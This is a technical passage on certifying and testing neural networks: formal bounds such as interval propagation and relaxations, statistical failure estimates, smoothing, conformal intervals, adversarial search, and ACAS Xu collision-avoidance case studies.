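An accurate network can also be easy to certify. According to *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), for any continuous function and any ε > 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and for which interval bound propagation (IBP) gives tight bounds. On every box of inputs, these bounds are within ε of the function's true minimum and maximum.

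Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved a version for networks that round. They make these assumptions:

- The number format has at least 5 exponent bits and at least 3 stored significand bits, with a mild limit on the second relative to the first. Half, single and double precision and bfloat16 all qualify.
- Every operation rounds to the nearest number, and each sum runs from left to right.
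- All inputs lie between −1 and 1.
- The activation function can output zero and a moderately sized number, separates low inputs from high ones at some threshold, and does not grow too fast. Correctly rounded versions of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh meet these conditions.

Under these assumptions, for any real-valued function, continuous or not, some network returns the correctly rounded value at every input, and IBP on that network gives the exact minimum and maximum of those values on every box. This is stronger than the real-number theorem because a number format contains only finitely many inputs. The result holds even for networks with no activation function, which could compute only linear functions in exact arithmetic, because rounding is itself non-linear.

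In this work, a classifier is "provably robust" in the narrower sense that IBP, applied to the ball around an input, gives a box of scores that all lead to the same label. Hwang and colleagues prove that for any robust classifier, there is a provably robust network that makes the same predictions on the chosen inputs, including any wrong ones. The main theorem is more useful for numerical tasks because it compares the output with a target.

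These theorems show only that a good network exists, not what typical trained networks are like. The network may be enormous. The floating-point construction, for example, uses a separate subnetwork for every box in certain sets of inputs, and a single input in single precision has about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ intervals between −1 and 1. The floating-point theorem also fixes the order of additions, so it does not cover a deployment that may reorder them. The battery team would still need to know the true core temperature for every pair of readings before it could build such a network.

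### Which networks an algorithm can find

For some problems, an accurate and stable network exists, but no algorithm can find it, even with unlimited computing time. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, proved this for a problem that arises in medical imaging.

The task is to recover an unknown signal x from measurements y = Ax + e, where e is noise and there are fewer measurements than unknowns. Many signals fit the measurements, so standard methods such as basis pursuit and LASSO select one whose entries have a small sum of absolute values. The network must return this signal. The training algorithm never receives A and y exactly, but it can obtain approximations to any desired precision.

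A small made-up example shows why that may not be enough. A sensor reports that a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, where a₁ and a₂ are both close to 1, and we want the solution with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂|. If a₁ is larger, the answer is (1/a₁, 0), and if a₂ is larger, it is (0, 1/a₂). If they are equal, every non-negative solution is equally good.

An algorithm must stop after reading finitely many digits. If a₁ and a₂ agree in all of them, a later digit could still make either one larger. The right answer may then be near (1, 0) or (0, 1), and any output is at least about 0.7 away from one of these points. The algorithm can't wait for a difference, because it would never stop when a₁ = a₂. Choosing between the two points at random works half the time. Solved examples don't help either if they also use approximate values of a₁ and a₂.

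The size of the unavoidable error depends on the problem. If the sensor reports 0.001 instead of 1, all distances shrink by a factor of 1,000. The output (0.0005, 0.0005) is then always within about 0.0007 of a right answer, so an algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.001 but not below 0.0001.

The theorem has the same dependence on digits. For every whole number K above 2, Colbrook and colleagues construct a class of problems for which networks that give the right answers on the samples exist, but:

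- No algorithm can reliably produce a network correct to K digits, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above 1/2.
- An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but there is no upper limit on the number of training examples it may need.
- An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits from a single training example.

The problems are well-conditioned by the standard measures, so the barrier does not come from nearly singular matrices, which made the residual misleading in the previous section.

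Colbrook and colleagues also trained two kinds of network on such problems, with 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 training samples. LISTA is a learned version of an iterative solver, and FIRENET is their own design. Here, K digits means an error of at most 10⁻ᴷ.

| K | Error needed for K digits | LISTA's error | FIRENET's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0026 |
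| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.0000015 |

Both networks reached K − 1 digits but not K. Supplying A and y to within 2⁻³⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰ made almost no difference.

This is a worst-case result about specially constructed problems. It does not show that a particular scanner's reconstruction problem is one of them, or that the unavoidable error would be large enough to matter. The accuracy in the last row would be sufficient for an engineer who needs five correct digits. The barrier also depends on A being known only approximately. In the invented example, a program that treats the stored values of a₁ and a₂ as exact can compare them, though its answer may be wrong for the physical sensor.

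#### When construction is possible

The invented problem is hard because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally simple signals that can produce the same measurement. No method can tell them apart, however it is trained. The preprint of the same work, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, gives a condition that excludes such pairs. Any two signals of the expected kind must satisfy

‖x − x′‖ ≤ C ‖A(x − x′)‖

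for some constant C, so signals with nearly equal measurements must be nearly equal themselves. The expected kind is a signal that is *sparse in levels*. Its coefficients fall into groups, such as the coarse and fine details of an image, and each group has its own limit on the number of non-zero entries.

The full condition on A, called the weighted robust null space property in levels, is somewhat stronger. When A meets it, an algorithm can construct a FIRENET that is both accurate and stable. The network's error has one part that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, one proportional to the measurement noise, and one that depends on how far the signal is from being sparse in levels. For measurements like those in MRI, A meets the condition with high probability when the frequencies to sample are chosen by a suitable random scheme.

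Experiments on images support this. Colbrook and colleagues found that small worst-case perturbations ruined the output of AUTOMAP, an existing network for MRI, while a FIRENET withstood perturbations at least as large. Another network, trained on pictures of ellipses, was quite stable but almost erased a detail that was absent from its training images.

Related theorems concern training more generally. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) shows that for many simple classification problems, training ReLU networks with a fixed architecture gives inaccurate or unstable classifiers, although accurate and stable ones exist. The stable ones need an architecture whose size can vary, so the result does not rule out training one by changing the architecture. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can always find the loss-minimizing weights of a certain small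 network. This limit matters less for a numerical task, because the user needs an accurate function and very different weights can compute nearly the same one.

### What a verifier can prove

IBP fails on some robust networks, and changing the network does not always fix this. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, give an example with one input and three labelled points. The output should be negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0, and it should keep the same sign at every distance below 1 from each point. This network does so:

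1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The network computes 1 − |x|, so its smallest output within r of 0 is 1 − r. Interval bound propagation (IBP) treats each ReLU output as an independent value between 0 and r, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r. IBP therefore proves robustness at 0 only for r below 1/2.

No other ReLU network avoids the problem completely. Any network with the required signs outputs 0 at both −1 and 1, where the sign changes. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a network has the same output at two inputs, IBP's range for some interval strictly between them also includes that output. The network's outputs between −1 and 1 are all positive, but IBP's range for the smaller interval includes 0, so IBP's robustness proof fails at some radius below 1.

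The theorem asks for a proof at *every* radius below 1, while an engineering specification usually fixes one. For a radius of 0.9, IBP can certify all three points for this network:

s(x + 1.05) − s(x − 0.95) − 1, where s(t) = 2 − ReLU(2 − 20 ReLU(t))

The function s is a steep step from 0 to 2. When x is between −0.9 and 0.9, the first step is complete and the second has not begun, so IBP computes the output as exactly 1. But the output now changes 20 times as fast near −1 and 1 as 1 − |x| does. These steep slopes do not matter for a label, but they would make a numerical network less stable.

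This trick needs two hidden layers. Suppose points are spaced 2 apart on a line and their labels alternate. By another of Mirman's theorems, IBP cannot certify a network with one hidden layer at radius 0.9 on eight or more such points, even though a robust network with one hidden layer exists. With two hidden layers, one can add a step for each change of label.

Mirman and colleagues suggest that these limits help explain why certified image classifiers are much less accurate than ordinary ones. This explanation is incomplete, because the 2019 approximation theorem shows that networks with nearly exact IBP bounds exist. These networks may be too large, or too hard to find by training.

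#### One ReLU at a time

Linear relaxation has a similar limit when there are two or more inputs. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, studied the tightest convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. It keeps CROWN's upper line and uses both 0 and z as lower lines. Their example is the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

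The upper line for the ReLU is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which is 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. The relaxation therefore cannot prove that the output is at most 1.2.

No finite ReLU network that computes the maximum exactly has exact limits on every box under this relaxation. To prove this, Baader and colleagues choose a suitable point where x = y and a neighbourhood small enough that each ReLU either never switches inside it or switches exactly on the line x = y. The whole network's limits there can be no tighter than those of the one-ReLU formula above.

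This is also a worst-case statement about exact limits. A certificate only needs limits tight enough for the tolerance, and the relaxation immediately proves that the output is at most 1.6. Smaller boxes reduce the excess, which for this formula is half the length of a side. A user doesn't need a relaxation here, because the maximum never decreases when an input grows, so its largest value on a box is at the upper corner.

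Branching removes the error with one split. If x ≥ y, the network outputs x, and otherwise it outputs y, so the output is at most 1 in both cases.

A *multi-neuron relaxation* bounds several ReLUs in a layer together, so it can exclude combinations of values that no input produces. Baader and colleagues prove that every piecewise linear function of one input can be represented by a network for which such a relaxation gives exact bounds. IBP can do this for monotonic functions but not for every convex function, while relaxations such as CROWN can do it for both. The multi-neuron theorem does not extend to several inputs. Error can also return in a deeper network, because even a joint relaxation of one layer may contain points that no input produces, and the bounds on the next layer must account for them.

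Branch and bound has no such gap for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic, though verification is NP-complete. The battery network has few enough linear pieces to check one by one, so these limits on relaxations would not prevent a proof.

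## Statistical estimates and searches for failures

When a network is too large for a verifier, a team can run it on random inputs and count the failures. A failure can be anything the team can check, such as a label that changes, an estimate that moves by more than 1.5 °C or an answer outside its tolerance. From the count, the team can compute an upper bound on how often the network fails, but the bound holds only for the distribution that the test inputs came from.

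### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the network fails with probability p on a random input. It then passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is larger than 1 − α^(1/n), this probability is below α. A team that sees no failures can therefore state, with confidence 1 − α, that

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

For n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, the limit is about 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 1,450 inputs. A single failure would raise it to about 9.2 × 10⁻⁴. The 99.9 per cent confidence describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate is above the limit, at most one such test in 1,000 finds no failures.

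The formula doesn't depend on the network's size or design. The test also covers rounding because it runs the actual program, provided the hardware and the order of operations are the same as in deployment. If a reference is available, the same test can measure correctness. For example, when compared with |x| on random inputs between −10 and 10, with a tolerance of 0.1, the network that always outputs 5 fails about 98 per cent of the time.

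The tests have to be independent. If a vehicle records 10,000 readings one second apart, most repeat the same conditions, so they count as far fewer than 10,000 independent tests. The team also has to finish the network before drawing the test inputs. If it tests 20 bad networks and keeps any that pass, the chance of accepting at least one rises from 0.1 per cent to as much as 2 per cent.

The distribution is harder to get right. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in the test, the limit on the failure rate in use is k times the limit from the test. Suppose freezing weather makes up 1 per cent of the battery team's tests but half of one customer's driving, and the readings are otherwise alike. Then k is 50, and the limit rises from 0.069 per cent to about 3.5 per cent.

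Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, argue that engineers often need a limit on the failure rate. Some risk is acceptable in most applications, and a large network for driving will almost certainly have some counterexamples, so a verifier that only finds one adds little.

### Rare failures

To show that p is at most 10⁻⁹ with the same confidence, a team needs 6.9 billion tests without a failure. Estimating a rate near 10⁻⁹ with an error of 10 per cent takes even more, about 100 billion samples, since a probability near 10⁻ʳ requires about 10ʳ⁺² samples for that error, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026).

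A tiny network can run that many times, but Webb and colleagues took around an hour to do 5 million runs of an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. At that speed, 6.9 billion runs would take about two months, and 100 billion would take more than two years.

#### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. It needs a score that is zero or more when the network fails and negative otherwise. For the battery network, the score could be the change in the estimate minus 1.5 °C. In the version Webb and colleagues use, the steps are:

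1. Draw N random inputs and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the scores reach, but never higher than zero.
3. Discard the inputs below the level and copy the others at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level. If some inputs are more likely than others, the rule also rejects some of the steps towards less likely ones.
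5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that passed each level.

Suppose the input is a single number from the standard normal distribution, and the network fails when the input exceeds 6. The true failure probability is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The first three levels are at about 1.28, 2.33 and 3.09, and the ninth is at about 6. A tenth of the samples pass each level, so the estimate is about 0.1⁹, or 10⁻⁹. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per input at each level, the estimate takes about 90 million runs instead of 100 billion.

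Webb and colleagues tested the method on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of the properties were false. Plain sampling with 10 billion inputs found no counterexample for 8 of them, while splitting found one for all 172. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting, compared with 3 minutes with plain sampling.

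They also tracked a handwritten-digit classifier during certified training for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. After about 20 rounds, the network became less robust to changes of up to 0.3. The certification method they compared against ran out of memory at that size, so it could not have detected the decline.

The product of the fractions estimates the failure probability, but it can be too low. The copies in step 4 remain partly related to each other, and Webb and colleagues found that keeping more than a tenth of the inputs at each level biased the results. Splitting can also miss a failure if the score rises only very close to it. For example, if the score rises gently towards a harmless peak on one side of the domain and has a narrow spike at a failure on the other, the samples gather at the harmless peak. The estimate then falls below a preset minimum, and the program reports zero.

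A related version replaces only the input with the lowest score in each round. If every replacement is a perfect independent sample, the number of rounds needed to raise all N scores to zero follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). For two inputs and p = 10⁻⁹, the mean is about 41. If the lowest score is still negative after 65 rounds, the team can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is below 10⁻⁹.

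In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (2021), Tit, Furon and Rousset use splitting as a hypothesis test and prove guarantees for finite numbers of samples. Their test accepts a network as locally robust if the estimated failure probability is below a critical level. The draft of Part 3 uses the same form of threshold. Their later paper, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), makes the estimate more efficient by using the network's gradients, which show how its output changes with each input.

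#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the failure probability p by drawing inputs from a distribution in which failures are common. To correct for the change of distribution, it scores each failing input as its likelihood under the real distribution divided by its likelihood under the new one. Passing inputs score zero, and the estimate is the average score over all samples.

In the example with failures above 6, the team could sample from a normal distribution centred on 6. About half of the samples then fail. A sample at 6 has a weight of e⁻¹⁸, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, and larger samples have smaller weights. About 700 samples are enough to estimate the probability to within roughly 10 per cent.

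If the network also fails below −6, the true probability doubles. Samples centred on 6 practically never reach −6, so the estimate doesn't change and is now half the true value, and the samples show no sign of the error.

In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) estimate the probability of rare failures in ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs. Their method uses a mixed-integer solver to find the most likely failing input, excludes the half-space beyond that point, and searches again until no failures remain. It then samples from a mixture of distributions centred on the points it found. As the threshold for failure rises, plain sampling needs exponentially more samples, but Bai and colleagues prove that their method avoids this. The solver still has to search the network exactly, so the method has the same difficulty with large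 networks as complete verification.

Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it usually works poorly with many inputs, though it can still succeed if the distribution it samples from is well placed. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) calculates the probability that a slope collapses, using 200 random numbers to describe how the soil varies. Here "failure" means a landslide, and the networks only calculate whether one occurs.

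| Method | Estimated probability of collapse | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed network, 300 importance samples | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5–12.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Faster network trained on 1,300 of those solutions, 4 million plain samples | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.8–7.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Bishop's method, a conventional slope calculation, importance sampling | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.73–1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The second interval is narrow because 4 million samples leave little sampling error, but it doesn't account for errors in the faster network. The conventional method gave about an eighth of the first estimate, so the choice of model matters much more here than the number of samples. Extrapolating from ordinary samples was also unreliable. A standard curve fitted to them gave a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻³, 2.7 times the importance-sampling estimate.

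#### Verifying a probability

A verifier can also work with probabilities directly. *BaB-prob* (2025) adapts branch and bound to claims such as "under Gaussian noise, the margin stays large enough with probability at least 0.99". Suppose the verifier splits the inputs into parts, then proves that parts with a total probability of 0.995 are safe and parts with a total probability of 0.001 are unsafe. This proves the claim for a threshold of 0.99 and disproves it for 0.9995, but a threshold of 0.998 would need more splitting.

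In tests on two toy networks, both versions of BaB-prob matched the known answers, while two earlier verifiers failed to prove some true claims. BaB-prob estimates the probability of each part by sampling, so its final verdict still comes with a stated confidence.

### Randomised smoothing

Sampling can also support a guarantee for every input in a ball if the team replaces its classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the input x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove the following guarantee for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

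If f gives the leading label with probability at least p, and p is above 1/2, then g returns the same label for every input closer to x than

σΦ⁻¹(p)

This is the radius formula from the section on floating-point execution with q = 1 − p. To see where it comes from, suppose f divides the input space with a flat boundary. The boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x for the leading label to have probability p. Moving x a distance d straight towards it lowers the probability to

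Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

which stays above 1/2 until d reaches σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues prove that no other classifier with the same p loses probability faster. The radius is also the largest possible one if p is all that anyone knows about f.

In practice p is unknown and must be estimated from samples. If all the samples agree, the observed fraction is 1, which would give an infinite radius in the formula. The program therefore uses a lower confidence limit for p. It first runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to choose the label, then counts how often that label appears in a fresh set of typically 100,000 copies. If the lower limit is not above 1/2, the program does not certify the input.

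Suppose all 100,000 samples agree, with α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5. If any other label counts as a failure, the zero-failure formula gives a lower bound on p of 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, the certified radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9. The radius would be 1.6 with 10,000 agreeing samples and 2.2 with a million. If only 99 per cent of the 100,000 samples agreed, it would be about 1.15.

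Cohen and colleagues applied this to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and reported these results:

| Radius | σ | Accuracy of the smoothed classifier (%) | Certified and correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 19 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

A radius of 1 allows a change of 25 brightness levels (out of 255) in 100 values of the image. More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy. Certifying one image took 110 seconds.

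The certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, not f, so f may still change its label after a tiny change to the input. A user who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which runs f on many noisy copies of the input for each prediction. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and the program declined to answer for 12 per cent of the images. This fell to 1 per cent with 10,000 copies.

The confidence level applies to each certificate separately, so a team that certifies 10,000 images at α = 0.001 should allow for around 10 wrong certificates. Rounding errors can cause more.

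### Smoothing a numerical output

For a network that outputs a number, the obvious approach is to average the outputs over the noise. However, the guarantee for an average depends on the whole range of possible outputs, since a rare extreme value can move it a long way. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead. They prove that if the input moves by less than ε, the new median lies between two percentiles of the noisy outputs at the original input:

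Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

Suppose the battery network computes the reference formula exactly, and the team adds noise with σ = 1 °C to both readings. At 40 °C on the surface and 20 °C in the air, the noisy outputs have a median of 50 °C and a standard deviation of about 1.58 °C. If each reading can be off by up to 0.5 °C, the input moves by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.71 °C. The new median lies between the 24th and 76th percentiles of the original noisy outputs, which are 48.9 and 51.1 °C. If the output can range from 0 to 100 °C, the corresponding guarantee for the average is only between 24 and 76 °C.

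The team also has to estimate the percentiles from samples. With 10,000 noisy outputs in ascending order, it can use roughly the 2,266th and the 7,735th as its limits. Each limit then holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, and the guaranteed bound on the change rises from about 1.12 to 1.19 °C. This bound applies to one pair of readings, whereas the Lipschitz bound of 1.28 °C holds throughout the domain.

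Smoothing can make an exact network inaccurate. The two-unit network computes |x| exactly, but with noise of σ = 1 its median output at x = 0 is about 0.67 instead of 0, because half of the noise values have magnitudes above 0.67. Less noise reduces this error but weakens the stability guarantee.

Chiang and colleagues tested median smoothing on object detectors, which output the coordinates of a box around each object. They smoothed the YOLOv3 detector using 2,000 noisy copies of each image and a program that removed most of the noise before detection. Smoothing lowered the detector's average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false detections, from 48.7 to about 32 per cent. The certified score was only 4.2 per cent. An attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects it found by just 1.1 percentage points, so the detector was probably much more robust than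 the certificates guaranteed. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) applies the same idea to networks that rate image quality.

### Conformal prediction intervals

A conformal interval is a range that should contain the true answer, so unlike smoothing, it provides information about correctness. The simplest version needs a trained network and a set of examples with known answers that were not used in training. The team calculates the network's absolute error on each example and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For n examples and a permitted miss rate of α, it takes the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, then adds it to each new estimate and subtracts it to get the ends of the interval.

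For example, the battery team could measure the core temperature of 99 new cells, one reading per cell. It would then use the 90th smallest error to set a 90 per cent interval. If that error is 1.4 °C, an estimate of 50 °C becomes an interval from 48.6 to 51.4 °C.

This works because the error on a new cell is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it is one of the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The argument requires the 100 cells to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. It doesn't require the errors to follow a normal distribution or the network to be accurate, although an inaccurate network produces a wide interval.

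The 90 per cent is an average over possible sets of 99 cells as well as over new cells. For a particular set, the true coverage typically differs from 90 per cent by about 3 percentage points. The intervals can also fail much more often in one part of the domain than in others. If the network makes large errors in freezing weather and 8 per cent of the readings come from such weather, the intervals could miss all of those readings and still reach 90 per cent overall.

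Exchangeability fails when conditions change, for instance as the cells age. This is why the statistical intervals in Dovelos's heart problem failed outside the training range. Very high coverage also requires a lot of data. A finite interval with a miss rate of 0.1 per cent needs at least 999 measured examples, and one with a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ needs almost a billion.

### Estimating the Lipschitz constant from samples

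A local Lipschitz constant, valid only near one input, can certify much larger radii than a global one, but computing it for a large network takes a lot of computation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduces CLEVER, a score that estimates the local constant from samples. The method relies on the fact that, within a ball, a margin cannot change faster than the size of its largest gradient there. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, states this fact in general form.

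CLEVER computes the gradient at many random points in the ball and records the largest gradient size in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and uses the distribution's finite upper end as its estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, so a margin of 1.2 and an estimate of 3 give a score of 0.4. The manual *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) explains that the score cannot exceed the radius of the ball, because the estimate may not apply outside the ball.

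Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A security guarantee requires a distance within which no change to the input can alter the label, but CLEVER's score can be larger than the smallest change that alters it.

A one-input example makes the problem clear. Suppose a classifier's margin is

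1 − 10⁶ ReLU(x − 0.3) + 10⁶ ReLU(x − 0.300002)

The margin is 1 for inputs up to 0.3, then drops to −1 over an interval two millionths wide, so the label changes just above 0.3. If CLEVER samples 10,000 points between −1 and 1, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them falls in that interval. All the sampled gradients are then zero, and the score around x = 0 is 1, the largest value possible, although the true distance to a label change is about 0.3.

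This is an example of *gradient masking*, where a network's gradients are useless for finding inputs that change its output. According to Webb and colleagues, CLEVER's estimate is often larger than a change to the input that has been shown to alter the network's output. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also describes the method as having a soundness problem.

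*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) extends the score to networks defended by a non-differentiable transformation of the input, a common cause of gradient masking. The result is still an estimate from samples. Fitting a smooth curve to the maxima is also questionable for a ReLU network, whose gradient takes only finitely many values. SMART, which the draft of Part 3 cites for separability, is similar.

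### Searching for failures

An adversarial search looks for a failing input deliberately instead of relying on chance. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every input coordinate by the full permitted amount in the direction that should make the output worse. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. For a numerical network, the search can try to increase the error if a reference value is available. Otherwise, it can try to increase the change in the output.

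A failure found this way is conclusive, because anyone can run the deployed network on the input and see the wrong output. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence, because it may have started in the wrong place. Consider the small network from the section on formal proofs:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose someone claims that the network's output is at most 1.5 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The claim is false, since the output at (1, 0) is 2. But a gradient search that starts at (−0.5, 0) never moves, because both units are inactive there and the gradient is zero. The search gets stuck in this way from a quarter of the square. From almost any other starting point, it quickly reaches an output of 2. With ten random starts, the chance that all get stuck is about one in a million.

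In larger networks, a search can miss failures even with restarts. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that researchers who suspect gradient masking have to design a stronger attack for that network, which is often difficult and slow. The paper treats masking as a matter of degree and tries to measure it without such an attack. Cohen and colleagues note that many defences that seemed to work later failed against stronger attacks.

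Random testing can miss failures that a deliberate search would find. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, and a linear classifier changes its label if the image moves a distance of 1 in one particular direction. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value moves the image a total distance of about 5.5, yet changes the label with a probability of only about 10⁻²³. No realistic number of random tests would find this failure, but for a linear classifier the gradient gives that direction exactly. Webb and colleagues accept that their method is a poor choice against an effective adversary, who cares about the nearest failure rather than how common failures are.

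The draft of Part 3 measures adversarial robustness as the share of inputs that a network misclassifies when an attack can change them by up to a fixed amount. A weak attack makes this share too low. The measure is most useful alongside certificates, because together they bound the true share from above and below. For example, Murray's real-arithmetic certificates and attacks on CIFAR-10 put the share of robust images between 46.1 and 66.6 per cent, provided that rounding does not invalidate any of the certificates.

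## Reports from engineering practice

Teams in aviation and electricity supply have applied verifiers to networks that replace or approximate a numerical computation. A table defines the correct output for aircraft collision avoidance, and an optimization problem defines it for power grids. No formula gives the correct output for networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft bearing.

### Collision avoidance: ACAS Xu

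ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its five advisories are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers model an encounter as a series of decisions under uncertainty and compute a score for each advisory in every situation. The system issues the advisory with the best score.

These scores take up too much memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the full set of scores for this family of systems needs hundreds of gigabytes. A version of the horizontal table reduced by a factor of about 180 still exceeds 2 GB, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

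The prototype therefore replaced the table with 45 networks. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes each network as having five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft meet determine which network to use. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) reports about 13,000 parameters per network, so all 45 fit into less than 2.5 MB in single precision.

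Katz and colleagues used Reluplex in 2017 to check ten properties of these networks. Each property gives a range for every input and a condition on the scores. For example, if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict".

Later verifiers are faster. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) found Reluplex slower than the other exact methods it compared on these networks. By 2026 ACAS Xu was a routine benchmark in VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, in which verifiers try to answer the same questions within a time limit. According to Ladner and colleagues, the time limits for all the questions in one benchmark may total at most six hours. Reluplex could take about that long on a single hard question. The competition's six hours is a limit, however, not a measured run time.

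#### Agreement with the table

Ten properties cover only a small part of what the table specifies. Proving that the network fully agrees with the table is much harder because the advisory depends on which score is best, so a tiny error can change it. Suppose the table scores a weak left turn at 10.00 and a weak right turn at 9.98, and the advisory is the turn with the higher score. A network whose scores are all within 0.02 of the table's could still advise turning right.

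In 2021 Damour and colleagues dealt with this by adding a *safety net*, a small lookup table of the situations in which the network might be wrong. The system checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. To build the safety net, they fixed both speeds and the time variable and divided the remaining situations into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network's advisory was consistent with the original table. DeepPoly settled the easier boxes, and two slower solvers worked on the rest. The two best networks agreed with the original table at rates of 95.4 and 95.8 per cent, and their safety nets needed only 162 and 39 kB.

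Christensen and colleagues instead ran their networks on every point of the table's grid. They used two open-source systems inspired by early prototypes: HCAS, which gives horizontal advisories, and VCAS, which gives vertical ones. The networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries, and a lookup table corrected the rest, so the combined system gives the right advisory at every grid point. The combined system takes up almost 1,000 times less space than the original table for HCAS and more than 10 times less for VCAS. The tables for the full operational systems are up to 10,000 times larger than these, and HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second.

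Real encounters nearly always fall between grid points, where a pointwise check proves nothing. The box method covers whole regions, but only for the reduced set of situations. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) suggests rounding the inputs to values in the training data when a system is simple enough. If those values are the grid points, the network receives only inputs that someone has checked, but it reacts to a slightly wrong position.

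Rounding on the aircraft's hardware could reverse the order of two nearly equal scores, so the team would need to repeat the check on that hardware.

#### Safety of the whole encounter

Even a system that always agrees with the table may fail to prevent a collision. Each advisory can satisfy its property while the sequence is useless, for example if the system keeps alternating between left and right.

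Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, analysed whole encounters for networks inspired by the ACAS X family. They used verifiers such as Reluplex to bound the network's outputs over a region of situations and so find the advisories it could give there. They then used a reachability method to compute every position the two aircraft could reach by following those advisories. Repeating these steps covers all the ways an encounter can develop, and the system is safe if none of them includes a collision.

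Julian and Kochenderfer proved safety for collision avoidance networks that give horizontal advisories and for ones that give vertical advisories. The proofs assume limits on how the aircraft can move, and some encounters became potentially unsafe when the researchers relaxed these limits. The guarantee therefore depends on how the pilot and the intruding aircraft behave, as well as on the network.

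Checking individual properties is still useful for finding faults. Cofer reports that Marabou, Reluplex's successor, was used to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction within 2,750 metres. But it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. In a separate demonstration, Collins paired a network with a conventional backup planner. A monitor predicted where each plan would take the aircraft and chose between them, so safety did not depend on a proof about the network.

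### Remaining life: the ForMuLA project

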